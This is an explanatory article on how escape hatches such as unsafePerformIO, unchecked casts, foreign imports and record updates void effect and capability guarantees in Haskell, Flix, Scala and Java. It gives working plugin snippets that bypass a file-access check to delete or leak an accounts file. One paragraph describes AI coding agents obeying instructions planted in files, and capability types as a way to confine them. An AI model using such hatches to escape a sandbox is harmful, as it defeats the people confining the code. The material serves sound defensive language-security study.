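# Escape hatches that void effect and capability guarantees in typed languages

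## What effect and capability types promise, and how the promise can fail

In some typed programming languages, a function's type shows what the function can do to the outside world, as well as what data it handles. In Haskell, Flix, and Scala 3 with experimental capture checking, a programmer can tell from the type whether a function might write a file or open a network connection. The compiler checks these types before the program runs. The Flix manual presents this as a security feature: a pure function cannot reach the file system or the network, so programmers can place more trust in unfamiliar code.

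Nearly all such languages also contain escape hatches, features that let code do things its types rule out. A program that uses one still compiles, but its type may be false. This matters most where people rely on the types instead of reading the code, as when a server compiles and runs programs that strangers send it.

### Side effects and pure functions

A side effect is anything a piece of code does besides computing its result, such as printing a line, deleting a file, or changing a variable that other code reads. A pure function has no side effects and computes its result only from its arguments, so a caller can store the result or compute it again without changing how the rest of the program behaves.

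Bao and Rompf (2025), in *Type, Ability, and Effect Systems*, found no universally agreed definition of purity and proposed one under which pure code must also terminate. Haskell's is looser, since a function with no effects in its type may still run forever or throw an exception. The looser definition is enough for questions of access, because running forever or throwing an exception doesn't let a function read anyone's files.

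Haskell separates effects from pure code with a type called `IO`. *Tackling the Awkward Squad* (Peyton Jones, 2001) describes a value of type `IO a` as an action that, when performed, may read or write something before delivering a value of type `a`. For example, `getChar` reads a character from the keyboard and has type `IO Char`. An action with nothing useful to deliver has type `IO ()`. The operator `>>=` chains two actions, passing the result of the first to the second. A Haskell program is a single action named `main`, and an action that never becomes part of `main` is never performed. So a program can build a list of two printing actions and compute the list's length without printing anything.

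Apart from escape hatches, Haskell has no function that turns an `IO Char` into a plain `Char`. Code that reads a character and uses it therefore has `IO` in its type, and so does any code that runs that code.

Flix marks effects more directly, using effect types that specify which side effects a piece of code may have. In the examples in Flix's *Effect System*, `1 + 2` has the type `Int32 \ {}`, with an empty set of effects, while a call that prints a greeting has the type `Unit \ IO`. A function can also require the functions passed to it to be pure. For example, `Set.exists`, which checks whether any element of a set passes a test, accepts only pure tests.

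### Capabilities and encapsulation

In another approach, code can use a resource, such as a file or a network connection, only if it holds a program value called a capability. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), whose coding standards cover the idea, traces the term to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn.

In *Joe-E*, Mettler, Wagner and Close (2010) describe a class `Log` that keeps its text in a private field and offers one method, `write`, which adds to the end. Only code that holds a reference to a `Log` object can access that log, and it can add entries but not erase them. A reviewer can confirm this by reading the `Log` class alone.

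A review this short depends on encapsulation, the rule that code outside a module can use only what the module exports. It also depends on outside code having no other way to reach what the module protects. In ordinary Java, any code can create a `File` object from a path, including the path of the log file on disk. Joe-E, a subset of Java, removes such freely available powers, because a limit on who holds which capability means little if any code can create a new one.

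In Scala's capture checking, a function's type lists the capabilities the function may hold. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains the notation. A function that takes a string and writes it to the file `f` has the type `String ->{f} Unit`, with its capabilities in braces. A plain arrow, as in `String -> Unit`, means that the function holds none.

### The promise in three parts

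The effects and capabilities in a type are an upper bound on what code can do. A function with `IO` in its type may do nothing, and a function that holds `f` may never write to it. *Designing with Static Capabilities and Effects* (Gordon 2020) examines the limits of inferring effects from the capabilities that code receives. The bound is too high, for example, when code mentions a capability only to pass it along. Such errors are inconvenient, but a bound that is too low is dangerous because the code can have effects that its type omits. According to Bao and Rompf, any meaningful effect system must at least ensure that code it types as pure is pure.

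The other two parts concern capabilities, which code must be unable to forge or forget. Code forges a capability when it creates one it was not given. It forgets a capability when it uses or holds one that the type no longer records.

An example from Odersky and colleagues shows how forgetting would work. A block of code receives a temporary file-system capability, `fs`, and tries to return a function that will read a secret file later. The function's type mentions `fs`, so the compiler prevents the function from leaving the block. A cast that deleted `fs` from the type would let the function out, and it would look harmless to later callers. Forging and forgetting both break the upper bound, because they leave code with a power that its type does not show.

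Effect and capability types promise soundness, which means that any program the type checker accepts behaves as its types describe. Researchers have proved soundness for many languages on paper, but Timany, Krebbers and colleagues (2024), in *A Logical Approach to Type Soundness*, point out two gaps in the usual theorem. It does not cover programs that use unsafe features, and it does not guarantee encapsulation, so one can prove it even for a language that lets any code access private data. Both gaps matter for a program that has to confine untrusted code.

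### An untrusted plugin

Terei, Mazières and colleagues (2012), in *Safe Haskell*, describe such a program. An application must run a plugin whose author may be malicious, and the plugin should be able to read and write certain files and do nothing else. The application's author defines a new type, `RIO`, for restricted input and output. Slightly simplified, the module looks like this:

```haskell
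module PluginAPI (RIO, runRIO, rioReadFile, rioWriteFile) where

newtype RIO a = UnsafeRIO (IO a)

runRIO :: RIO a -> IO a
runRIO (UnsafeRIO action) = action

rioReadFile :: FilePath -> RIO String
rioReadFile path = UnsafeRIO (do
    allowed <- pathOK path
    if allowed then readFile path else return "")
```

The top line lists what the module exports. The `newtype` line defines an `RIO` action as a wrapped `IO` action. The module does not export `UnsafeRIO`, the constructor function that does the wrapping. `pathOK` implements the application's policy on file names. The module also contains `rioWriteFile`, which has the same structure as `rioReadFile`, and `RIO`'s own versions of `return` and `>>=`.

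The plugin must supply a value `runMe` of type `RIO ()`, and the application performs `runRIO runMe`. The plugin cannot touch other files because its author can build such a value in only a few ways. The author can write `return ()`, which does nothing, or use `rioReadFile` and `rioWriteFile`, which both call `pathOK` before opening a file. The author can also chain these actions with `>>=`, which adds no effects of its own, and use pure code to work out file names and contents. Running a plugin of any size therefore performs only file operations that passed the check. An ordinary `IO` action that empties the accounts file would still compile, but it would never run, because the application performs only `runMe` and the plugin cannot wrap an `IO` action in `RIO`.

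The argument rests on three premises about the language:

1. Pure code has no effects.
2. Hidden constructors stay hidden.
3. No cast turns an `IO` action into an `RIO` action.

Terei and colleagues list four attacks that work in unrestricted Haskell, each of which breaks a premise. `unsafePerformIO`, which runs an action inside supposedly pure code, breaks the first premise, as does a foreign function wrongly imported with a pure type. Template Haskell, which generates code during compilation, breaks the second by reaching the `UnsafeRIO` constructor. In the fourth attack, which relied on a feature of Haskell as it was in 2012, a plugin could supply false information about its types, make a library treat `RIO` and `IO` as the same type, and so obtain the forbidden cast. Safe Haskell, the compiler extension that the paper introduces, is designed to block all four.

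The second premise is easy to lose by accident. Both the paper and GHC's *Safe Haskell*, the current manual page of the main Haskell compiler, declare `runRIO` as a record field and export it. Haskell's syntax for updating a record needs only the name of the field. A plugin could therefore take the harmless action `return ()` and replace its contents:

```haskell
runMe = (return ()) { runRIO = writeFile "accounts.db" "" }
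```

The result has type `RIO ()`, empties a file without checking `pathOK`, and uses no unsafe feature. Defining `runRIO` as a separate function, as in the earlier listing, prevents this.

The promise covers every plugin that compiles, so a single compiling plugin that empties the accounts file refutes it. The attacker chooses which plugin to submit, so one escape hatch that the plugin can reach is enough to break the promise, even one that most Haskell programmers never use. But an unsafe function inside a library does no harm if the library exports only functions that are safe to call.

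### Why languages have escape hatches

A Haskell programmer can build a line reader out of `getChar`, but `getChar` itself has to be supplied as a primitive because it cannot be built from anything simpler. Peyton Jones observes that the number of such primitives has no natural limit, so a language needs some way to call the operating system's libraries. The compiler cannot check what the called code does. Klabnik makes the same point about languages in general in *Does unsafe undermine Rust's guarantees*, arguing that even a memory-safe language needs an implementation that does unsafe things to interact with the operating system and the hardware.

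Speed is another reason to use escape hatches. Haskell's widely used `ByteString` library offers pure operations on byte strings, but stores the bytes in mutable arrays that it reads through unsafe functions. Callers cannot tell that the library does this, and they get much better performance than a purely functional version would give. Type systems also reject some programs that would have run correctly, and a cast lets the programmer override the checker.

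Terei and colleagues note that Haskell implements lazy evaluation by overwriting memory, which is just as dangerous inside the compiler and runtime as elsewhere. Removing every escape hatch from the surface language would therefore still leave trusted code, meaning the compiler, runtime and libraries that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. The practical choice is how much code to trust and who may add to it.

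### Four kinds of failure

Named hatches are features whose documented purpose is to get around the type system. They are the easiest hatches to find because a reviewer can search for their names, and a compiler can forbid them. The best-known example is `unsafePerformIO`. Flix has `unchecked_cast`, and its manual includes an example that uses it to relabel a printing operation as pure, next to a warning that such casts are extremely dangerous.

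Ordinary features that act as escape hatches are harder to spot because their designers meant them for something else. Serialization, which turns objects into bytes and back, can produce an object that no constructor checked. Mettler and colleagues found a similar problem in `finalize()`, a Java method that the garbage collector calls on an object before discarding it. Their class `OddInt` has a constructor that throws an exception when it receives an even number. An attacker writes a subclass and passes zero to the constructor, which fails. The garbage collector later calls the subclass's `finalize()`, which stores a reference to the half-built object. The attacker now has an `OddInt` that contains zero, without having used a cast or any feature marked unsafe. Haskell's record update, applied to the plugin, is another example of an ordinary feature acting as an escape hatch.

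Even a language with no dangerous features on paper can have soundness bugs, which are errors in a type system or compiler that let accepted code break its types. In 2012, GHC had a long-standing one in a feature that generates routine code for new types. Terei and colleagues used it to add numbers to a list whose module was supposed to keep them out, and judged the result as bad as `unsafePerformIO`. Banning known escape hatches does not protect against bugs that nobody has reported yet.

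An outside route bypasses the type system without breaking it, through a permitted operation whose consequences the type checker cannot track, such as starting another program. If the plugin's interface also offered a way to run shell commands, the plugin's type would be accurate, but the accounts file would still be at risk. Odersky and colleagues concede that in their own system, once code starts an external process, the guarantee is only as good as the list of commands the code may run. According to GHC's documentation, even compiling a module can launch arbitrary processes, for instance through a custom preprocessor, so a server takes a risk by compiling a stranger's plugin, even if it never runs it.

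### Careless and hostile authors

How much these failures matter depends on who writes the code. A careless but well-meaning author is unlikely to type `unsafePerformIO` by accident, and even less likely to build a subclass that rescues half-made objects from the garbage collector. A convention may be enough to guard against carelessness. Terei and colleagues credit the "cultural norms" of Haskell programmers for pure interfaces generally behaving as pure, even though the language did not guarantee it. Outside routes are the exception, because an honest programmer may run a shell script for good reasons without considering what else it does.

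A hostile author needs only one of these hatches. A convention gives no protection, because the attacker has no reason to follow it. The rarity of soundness bugs gives none either, because the attacker can search for one and build the plugin around it. In the `Log` example, Mettler and colleagues grant that the rest of a Java program would probably not break into the private field, but a reviewer would have to read the entire application to be sure.

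An AI agent that writes code does not fit neatly into either group. It may have no harmful aim of its own and still follow instructions that an attacker planted in a file or web page, which is why Odersky and colleagues treat agents as adversaries. They also expect companies to run hundreds or thousands of agents with little supervision, and they think simple mistakes at that scale are very likely to lead to serious vulnerabilities.

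## unsafePerformIO: running effects inside pure code

`unsafePerformIO` has the type `IO a -> a`. It performs an action and returns the result as a plain value, without `IO` in its type. Given `getChar`, for example, it waits for a key and returns a `Char` that the rest of the program can treat like any other character. *GHC.IO.Unsafe*, its official documentation on the Haskell package archive Hackage, calls it a "back door" into `IO`. It is safe only if the action has no side effects and does not depend on its environment, and the compiler checks neither condition.

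### What a hostile plugin can do with it

The `RIO` plugin was safe only as long as pure code had no effects. With `unsafePerformIO`, its author can write this:

```haskell
runMe :: RIO ()
runMe = case unsafePerformIO (writeFile "accounts.db" "") of
    () -> return ()
```

The `writeFile` action has type `IO ()`, so `unsafePerformIO` turns it into a plain `()`, the empty result. Haskell is lazy, so it computes a value only when something needs it, and here the `case` needs the `()` before it can continue to `return ()`. When the application performs `runRIO runMe`, evaluating the `case` empties the accounts file without calling `pathOK`. The plugin then finishes with `return ()`, which does nothing.

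A plugin can steal data in the same way:

```haskell
runMe = rioWriteFile "public.txt" (unsafePerformIO (readFile "accounts.db"))
```

The application checks the name `public.txt`, allows the write, and copies the accounts into a public file. Judging by its type, the text is an ordinary string that the plugin computed itself. A stricter interface would not help, because even if the application accepted only a pure function from `Int` to `Int`, the effect would happen when the application used the function's result.

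### The clock example

`unsafePerformIO` also causes trouble for honest authors. Terei and colleagues illustrate this with `usec`, an action that reads the system clock in microseconds:

```haskell
f x = x + unsafePerformIO usec
```

In pure code, computing something once and using the result twice gives the same answer as computing it twice, but with `f` it may not. The expression `let x = f 3 in x + x` reads the clock once and doubles the result, so its value is always even. The expression `f 3 + f 3` may read the clock twice. If the readings are 1,000,000 and 1,000,001, the calls return 1,000,003 and 1,000,004, and the sum is odd.

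A programmer who tidies `f 3 + f 3` into the `let` form therefore changes what the program does. GHC makes similar changes on its own when it optimises a program, because they are harmless for code that really is pure. Hackage's documentation warns about three of these optimisations:

- **Inlining** replaces a call with the body of the function. If GHC inlines a call to `unsafePerformIO`, the effect may run more often than the author intended. The documentation tells authors to put a `NOINLINE` mark on any function that calls it.
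- **Common subexpression elimination** computes two identical expressions once and shares the result. Two global variables that both start as a new, empty cell could become a single variable. The compiler flag `-fno-cse` turns this off.
- **Let-floating** moves an expression out of a function if it does not depend on the function's argument, so that the program computes it only once. A function that should create a new cell on every call may then return the same cell each time. Authors can switch let-floating off with `-fno-full-laziness` or make the expression depend on the argument.

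GHC can move `unsafePerformIO usec` out of the clock function `f` by let-floating, because the expression does not use `x`. If it does, the program reads the clock once, and every later call adds the same stale time.

The documentation adds that these precautions are necessary but may not be sufficient, and that other compilers may need different ones. The order of effects is also uncertain. A mailing-list post in the thread *Bad interaction of inlinePerformIO and mutable vectors* includes a program that stores the letter A in a mutable vector, overwrites it with B inside `unsafePerformIO`, and prints the vector. Compiled with GHC 7.8.3, the program printed B without optimisation and A with optimisation.

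### How GHC represents IO

The order is uncertain because of how GHC represents actions. An `IO` action is a function that takes a token standing for the state of the outside world and returns a new token along with its result. The operator `>>=` passes the token from one action to the next, so an action cannot start until the one before it has produced a token.

`unsafePerformIO` runs its action on a fresh token and discards the token that comes back, so no token links the effect to the actions around it. GHC can perform the effect earlier or later than the programmer expected, or not at all if the program never needs the result.

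Two threads may need the same value at once, so `unsafePerformIO` checks that only one thread is performing the action. A faster variant, `unsafeDupablePerformIO`, omits the check, so the action may run several times. A duplicate run may stop halfway without raising an exception, so cleanup code may never run.

### Building a cast between any two types

A hostile author can also use `unsafePerformIO` to convert a value of any type into any other type. The method uses an `IORef`, a mutable cell. The action `newIORef []` creates one containing an empty list. An empty list can have any element type, so the action has type `IO (IORef [a])` for every `a`.

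Normally this is harmless. If a program creates the cell inside `IO` with `ref <- newIORef []`, the name `ref` has one type from then on, and a program that stores numbers in the cell can read back only numbers. But Augustsson (2007), in *unsafePerformIO*, a post to a Haskell mailing list, showed how to avoid that limit. With the names changed, his code is:

```haskell
cell :: IORef [a]
cell = unsafePerformIO (newIORef [])

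cast :: a -> b
cast x = unsafePerformIO (do
    writeIORef cell [x]
    ys <- readIORef cell
    return (head ys))
```

It works as follows:

1. `unsafePerformIO` removes `IO`, which makes `cell` an ordinary definition. An ordinary definition can have a general type, and the compiler chooses a specific type each time the program uses it.
2. Haskell computes `cell` once and keeps the result. As ppetr, in *CoerceUsingUnsafe*, explains, every use therefore refers to the same place in memory.
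3. `writeIORef` treats the cell as an `IORef [a]` and stores a list containing `x`.
4. `readIORef` treats the same cell as an `IORef [b]`. The compiler accepts this because `cell` has that type too.
5. `head` takes the only element out of the list. It is still `x`, but its type is now `b`.

If GHC inlined `cell`, each use could create a separate cell and the trick would fail. An attacker can prevent this with the `NOINLINE` pragma, which the documentation also recommends for legitimate code.

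The documentation's example stores the number 42 in such a cell and reads it back as text, which crashes the program. *IOExts*, an older manual page, has the same example and warns that there is no easy way to rule it out.

An attacker can do more with the cast than crash a program. In the plugin, a single line is enough:

```haskell
runMe = cast (writeFile "accounts.db" "")
```

GHC stores an `RIO` action in memory the same way it stores the `IO` action inside it, so the converted action runs normally. The cast breaks the premise that no cast turns `IO` into `RIO`. It also makes hiding the `UnsafeRIO` constructor pointless, because `cast` can make the same conversion. `unsafePerformIO` therefore defeats all three premises of the plugin's safety argument.

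### Why the trick fails in ML

Languages in the ML family, such as OCaml, let any function have side effects without showing them in its type. Creating a mutable cell is an ordinary expression in these languages, so a program could attempt the trick without an unsafe function. *Value Restriction* (2019) gives an example in OCaml-like code. The program creates a cell that can supposedly hold an optional value of any type, stores the text "A" in it, reads it back as a number, and subtracts 3. The program would crash if the compiler accepted it.

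OCaml rejects it under a rule called the value restriction. An expression can have a general type only if it is already a value, such as a function. Creating a cell is a computation, so the new cell gets a single type, which OCaml settles when the program first uses it. The text and the number therefore cannot share a cell.

Haskell has no value restriction. The post *Using Haskell to investigate ML's value restriction* explains that Haskell doesn't need one because programs can create and use an `IORef` only inside `IO`. In the online discussion *Violating memory safety with Haskell's value restriction*, one participant suggests that `IO` is a "reification" of the value restriction, meaning that the type serves the same purpose as the rule. `unsafePerformIO` lets a program create a cell outside `IO`, and nothing in Haskell then stops the cell from having a polymorphic type.

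Another participant observes that Haskell's type safety depends on hiding the functions that GHC uses to represent actions. Code that could unwrap an `IO` action and supply its own token could define its own `unsafePerformIO`. A safe subset must therefore stop untrusted code from using the internals of `IO`, as well as `unsafePerformIO` itself.

### Memo tables and ByteString

One legitimate use of `unsafePerformIO` is a memo table, which stores the results of earlier calls so that a program does not recompute them. *IOExts* includes a small version, `cache`, which stores the last argument and its result in a mutable cell. Callers can tell whether a result came from the cell or from a new computation only by how long it took.

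A programmer who memoises a function with `unsafePerformIO` must make sure that the table returns a result only for the argument that produced it, and that it works when several threads use it or when the function calls itself. A comment in GHC's source code on Hackage describes how this can go wrong. A memoised function locks its table, sets up a call to the underlying function, stores the result, and unlocks the table. Laziness normally delays the call until after the unlocking. If GHC makes the call early because the program will need the result anyway, a recursive call tries to lock the table a second time and the program hangs. GHC's developers changed `unsafePerformIO` to hide the result from that optimisation. ByteString's developers keep their own version without the change, and in a comment in Hackage's *Data.ByteString.Internal.Type* they call it "very questionable" whether such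 memo functions should work at all.

ByteString keeps its bytes in mutable buffers, so the library must ensure that nothing writes to a buffer once a caller has the string, and that nothing reads a buffer before it is filled. The reading functions have pure types and take no token, so GHC can sometimes move a read ahead of the writes that fill the buffer. Version 0.11.5.0 added a function that prevents this by hiding the buffer's address from the optimiser until the writes are complete.

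### A false promise in a JSON library

For speed, ByteString also uses a more dangerous relative of `unsafePerformIO`. Duncan Coutts, a ByteString developer, renamed it from `inlinePerformIO` to `accursedUnutterablePerformIO` to discourage others from using it. It supplies the same token on every call, and GHC inlines it. GHC may then treat two actions that begin in the same way as one repeated expression and merge them.

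This appears to be what happened in a bug that users first reported against aeson, a widely used JSON library. A small program in GHC's issue tracker reproduces it. Without optimisation, the program correctly prints `{"val1":1,"val2":2}`, but with optimisation it prints `{"val1":1,"val1":2}`. Each field name takes up seven bytes with its quotation marks and colon, and the program creates a seven-byte buffer for each inside `accursedUnutterablePerformIO`. The bug disappeared when the reporter changed the length of either name or used plain `unsafePerformIO`, as one would expect if GHC had merged the two buffers.

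The affected code compiled and ran without an error, but its output had the wrong field name. The reporter wondered whether GHC was at fault, but the changelog in Stackage's *Welcome to aeson* attributes the mistake to aeson, whose version 2.1.1.0 replaced an "incorrect" use of `accursedUnutterablePerformIO` with `unsafeDupablePerformIO`.

The binary library had contained a similar mistake. A reader of its source code noticed that it created a buffer inside `inlinePerformIO`, so separate calls might share one buffer. In *dangerous inlinePerformIO in Data.Binary(?)*, dons, one of the developers, agreed that this broke the first rule for using the function, never to allocate memory directly inside it, and submitted a fix.

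ByteString's developers still use `accursedUnutterablePerformIO` because it is fast. After a program called darcs crashed in 2018, its developer started a thread, Franksen (2018), *opt out of accursedUnutterablePerformIO*, asking for a way to build ByteString without the function. John Wiegley replied that the safer `unsafeDupablePerformIO` made his tests 15% slower. Coutts added that several people had audited ByteString's uses of the function and were confident that they were sound. The crash turned out to come from darcs's own handling of ByteString's internals, but Franksen still doubted that the last 15% of speed was worth such brittle code. Callers have to rely on the audits because the compiler cannot check that these uses are sound.

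### runST, a version with a proof

Some functions need mutable memory only while they run. For these, Haskell offers `ST`, which is similar to `IO` except that its actions can only create, read and change mutable memory. They cannot open files or use the network. `runST` performs such an action and returns a plain value, as `unsafePerformIO` does, but its type is stricter:

```haskell
runST :: (forall s. ST s a) -> a
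```

The `s` labels the region of memory that the action uses, and it appears in the type of every cell the action creates. The action must work for every possible `s`, so its result type, `a`, cannot contain `s`. This keeps cells from leaving the action that created them. It also blocks the universal cast, because the compiler rejects `runST (newSTRef [])`, the equivalent of the definition of `cell`, which would have to return a cell labelled `s`.

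When Launchbury and Peyton Jones introduced `runST` in 1994, they argued informally that it was safe. Timany, Stefanesco and colleagues (2018), in *A Logical Relation for Monadic Encapsulation of State*, proved it for a small model language and checked the proof in Coq, a proof assistant. The model, like a real implementation, keeps all cells in one shared memory and overwrites them in place. They proved that evaluating an expression once and using the value twice is equivalent to evaluating it twice, which is the law that the clock example breaks. They also proved that evaluating a pure expression never reads or changes memory that already existed, though it may allocate more.

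The model language is not lazy, and the proof does not cover GHC's optimiser. The proof supports the design of `runST`, but a compiler bug could still break the guarantee.

`runST` cannot replace every use of `unsafePerformIO`. A memo table has to persist between calls, but `runST` does not let a cell outlive the action that created it. ByteString also needs more than `runST` because it reads memory outside Haskell's control, which GHC treats as an `IO` effect.

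### Related hatches in Haskell and other languages

Other languages with effect types have similar functions:

| Language | Feature | What happens to the type |
|---|---|---|
| Haskell | `unsafePerformIO` | `IO a` becomes `a` |
| Haskell | `unsafeCoerce` | `a` becomes any other type `b` |
| Haskell | `unsafeInterleaveIO` | `IO a` stays `IO a`, but the action runs later |
| PureScript | `unsafePerformEffect` | `Effect a` becomes `a` |
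| Idris | `unsafePerformIO` | `IO a` becomes `a` |
| Koka | `unsafe-total` | a computation with effects becomes one without |
| Flix | `unchecked_cast` | the programmer states a new type or effect |

`unsafeCoerce` provides the universal cast directly. Cardano API's *Unsafe.Coerce*, a hosted copy of Haskell's documentation, lists some legitimate uses, such as converting values of different types to a common placeholder type so that they fit in one list, then converting each back before use. GHC's issue tracker describes a crash caused by optimisation, in which the compiler moved a converted value out of the only branch where the conversion was valid. The suggested workaround was again `NOINLINE`.

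`unsafeInterleaveIO` delays an action until something needs its result. It leaves `IO` in the type, so the plugin could not use it to disguise a file operation as an `RIO` action. But Haskell uses it to read files lazily, so apparently pure code can trigger a read when it examines the text. The delayed action should run once, but GHC's issue tracker includes a program in which 1,000 threads needed the same result and the action ran 1,000 times after optimisation.

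Flix separates safe conversions from unsafe ones. Flix's *Checked Type and Effect Casts* says that the compiler verifies every `checked_cast` and `checked_ecast`, which can only convert to a more general type or effect. `unchecked_cast` has no such limit. In Flix's *Unchecked Type and Effect Casts*, casting a pair of numbers to a single integer throws an exception at runtime. The manual's relabelled printing operation produces no comparable error to reveal that its type is false.

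Libraries can add escape hatches too. The Haskell library effectful, which has its own effect types, includes a function called `reallyUnsafeLiftMapIO`. According to Hackage's *Effectful.Dispatch.Static.Unsafe*, this function can introduce arbitrary `IO` actions into computations that are supposed to be pure. A compiler that blocked only the functions in the table would still allow it.

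## Foreign function interfaces: signatures nobody checks

A foreign function interface (FFI) lets a program call functions written in another language, usually C. In Haskell, the programmer chooses the type of each foreign function. Terei and colleagues observe that giving one a pure type amounts to using `unsafePerformIO`, because the compiler cannot check the programmer's claim. A plugin author who cannot use `unsafePerformIO` can therefore get the same result by calling a C function and declaring it pure.

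### One call from declaration to return

This line makes C's sine function available in Haskell:

```haskell
foreign import ccall "sin" c_sin :: Double -> Double
```

A call to it goes through these steps:

1. The programmer writes the declaration, which gives the function's name in C and a Haskell type. The compiler does not look at the C source.
2. The compiler generates instructions that put a `Double` where, by the platform's conventions, a C function expects to find its argument.
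3. The linker, which joins the compiled pieces of a program, looks for a function named `sin`. It matches the name only, because compiled C code normally contains no record of a function's type.
4. When the program makes the call, the processor jumps to the C code. This native code runs in the same process as the Haskell code, so it can read and write the process's memory and ask the operating system for anything the process may do.
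5. The C code leaves its result in the agreed place. Haskell reads whatever is there as a `Double`.

The declared type is correct here, since `sin` only computes a number from its argument. It is also useful, because with the type `Double -> IO Double` every formula containing a sine would need `IO` in its type.

C's `rand` updates a hidden variable and returns a different number on each call. A Haskell programmer can import it as if it were a constant of type `CInt`, Haskell's type for C's `int`. The program compiles, but GHC may then call `rand` once and reuse the result throughout.

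A hostile author can import something worse. C's `unlink` deletes a file, and Haskell programs normally link to the C library that contains it, so the plugin does not have to include any C code of its own:

```haskell
foreign import ccall "unlink" deleteFile :: CString -> CInt

runMe :: RIO ()
runMe = deleteFile (Ptr "accounts.db"#) `seq` return ()
```

The `#` produces text in the form C expects, and `seq` computes the value on its left before returning the one on its right. When the application performs `runRIO runMe`, the plugin deletes the accounts file without calling `pathOK`. The plugin could also import C's `system`, which runs a shell command, to start any program the application's user may run.

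With the correct type `CString -> IO CInt`, the attack fails because the plugin cannot turn an `IO` action into an `RIO` action. Safe Haskell therefore requires every foreign import to have an `IO` type.

### Native code that corrupts memory

An accurate effect type does not limit what native code does once it runs. OpenJDK's *JEP 472* (2023), a proposal to restrict native code in Java, gives the example of a C function that Java can call with an ordinary integer. The function treats the integer as a memory address and stores the number 3 there:

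```c
*(int*)ptr = 3;
```

If the address belongs to the Java virtual machine (JVM), the program that runs Java code, the JVM may crash long after the function has returned. Java cannot prevent the crash or catch it as an exception. The function's Java signature is still correct, since the function takes an integer and returns nothing.

Such a write causes undefined behaviour, which can affect code that never calls C. *JEP 500* (Pressler and Buckley, 2025), a later proposal, warns that Java's objects, arrays and types then "no longer have integrity". For example, a program might read past the end of an array without the usual exception. In the plugin's application, a stray write could change the result of `pathOK` from a refusal to an approval, even if every Haskell type in the program were accurate.

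A false effect signature is a more contained problem than memory corruption. It is wrong about one function, and a programmer can fix it by correcting the type. After memory corruption, any value in the program may no longer match its type, and no signature on the foreign function prevents that.

Native code can also get past encapsulation without a stray write. The Java Native Interface (JNI), Java's older way of calling C, gives C code functions that read and change private fields. OpenJDK shows how to use them to alter a Java string, which is supposed to be unchangeable. Bateman (2025), an OpenJDK engineer, wrote in a code review that JNI "has never done any access checking". A private field therefore doesn't protect the text in a class like `Log` from native code in the same process.

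### Bugs in Java's own native code

Even a program written entirely in Java depends on native code, because Java's standard library contains a great deal of it. Tan and Croft (2008), in *An Empirical Security Study of the Native Code in the JDK*, counted over 800,000 lines of C and C++ in version 1.6 of the Java Development Kit (JDK), up from 500,000 in version 1.4.2. They ran bug-finding tools over about 38,000 of these lines, inspected the results by hand, and found 126 errors that an attacker could trigger. They classed 59 of these as security-critical, meaning that an attacker could use them to crash the JVM, take it over or gain privileges.

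Some of the errors came from differences between the two languages. A Java exception interrupts a method immediately, but an exception raised from C takes effect only after the C function returns. Tan and Croft found 11 places where the C code did not account for this delay. In one, a function raised an out-of-memory exception and then tried to write to the memory it had failed to obtain, which would crash the JVM.

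Another 38 errors involved C code that received a Java integer and used it as a memory address. Java's compression class `Deflater`, for example, stores the address of the C library's data as an integer in a private field, because Java has no type for a C pointer. Tan and Croft did not class these errors as security-critical, because Java's default policy stopped untrusted code from using reflection, a feature that can change private fields. Where reflection is available, an attacker can replace the stored address. One `Deflater` method then reads from the new address and another writes to it.

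Reflection can break encapsulation in pure Java, but it needs native code like this to read or write arbitrary memory. Tan and Croft recommended that the C code keep its pointers in a table and give Java only an entry number, which the C code could check before each use.

### Bugs between Rust and C

Rust is designed to guarantee memory safety, and it requires programmers to mark foreign calls as `unsafe`. McCormack, Sunshine and Aldrich (2024), in *A Study of Undefined Behavior Across Foreign Function Boundaries in Rust Libraries*, tested how well Rust libraries handle those calls. Miri, the interpreter usually used to detect undefined behaviour in Rust, cannot find errors that happen inside C code. McCormack and colleagues therefore combined it with an interpreter for LLVM code, an intermediate form that C compilers can produce, to follow a program as it moves between Rust and C.

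The researchers started with all the libraries on crates.io, Rust's public package repository, and selected the tests that called foreign functions their tool could run. In the resulting 9,130 tests from 957 libraries, they found 46 bugs across 37 libraries. Nine were memory leaks, which waste memory but do not make types unreliable. By December 2024, maintainers had confirmed and fixed 28 of the 46, and nobody had identified any as a security vulnerability.

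The true number of bugs in these libraries is probably higher. On average, 61% of the tests stopped early because the tool did not support an operation they needed, and another 10% timed out. However, the researchers did not check whether any of the bugs changed what a normally compiled program did.

Six of the bugs were wrong declarations, all written by hand. One used a 32-bit integer where the C function expected a type whose size depends on the machine, so it was correct only on 32-bit computers. Others left out the return type. Rust's compiler accepted them all because it does not compare declarations with the C code. Tools such as bindgen can avoid these mistakes by generating the declarations from C header files.

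A bug in flate2, a compression library, shows how two pieces of code can be acceptable separately and still produce undefined behaviour together. The Rust project maintains flate2, which had more than 130,000 downloads a day. Rust normally allows only one active mutable reference to a value, and its compiler relies on this when it optimises. The bug arose as follows:

1. Rust creates a stream object and passes a mutable reference to a C function.
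2. The C function saves a copy of the pointer in its own data, as C permits.
3. Rust later changes the stream through a new mutable reference. Under Rust's rules, the saved pointer is no longer valid.
4. The C library reads the stream through the saved pointer, which is undefined behaviour.

The researchers fixed it by having the Rust code always access the stream through a single raw pointer, which does not imply exclusive access.

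Of the 46 bugs, 43 needed a fix in the Rust code or in the declarations between the two languages, and three needed one in the C code. A reliable C library is therefore not enough to prevent such bugs, though the figures are not evidence that C code is otherwise sound, because the tool was built to find errors involving Rust. In one encryption library, a Rust function accepted two arrays and a key size and passed them to C without checking that the arrays were long enough. A caller who chose too large a size could make the C code read or write outside the arrays.

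Many programs inherit these risks from libraries. McCormack and colleagues found that only 2.1% of the usable packages on crates.io declared foreign functions, but 10.4% had a version that depended directly on a package that did. In *A Mixed Methods Study on the Implications of Unsafe Rust for Interoperation* (2024), McCormack, Dougan and colleagues interviewed 19 developers who used unsafe Rust and surveyed another 160. These developers tried to keep their own unsafe code small and well documented, but rarely audited their dependencies.

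### Who may make a foreign call

Since the compiler cannot check foreign code, several languages restrict who may call it. Java is moving towards a rule that the developer of an application must approve native code, even when it belongs to a library. The developer names the approved modules when starting the program:

```
java --enable-native-access=M1,M2 ...
```

The rule applies to loading a native library and to linking a Java method to a function inside it. Code that calls a native method in an approved module needs no approval of its own. A developer can approve all the code on the class path, the traditional place for Java libraries, by writing `ALL-UNNAMED`. OpenJDK recommends approving individual modules instead, to limit the risk.

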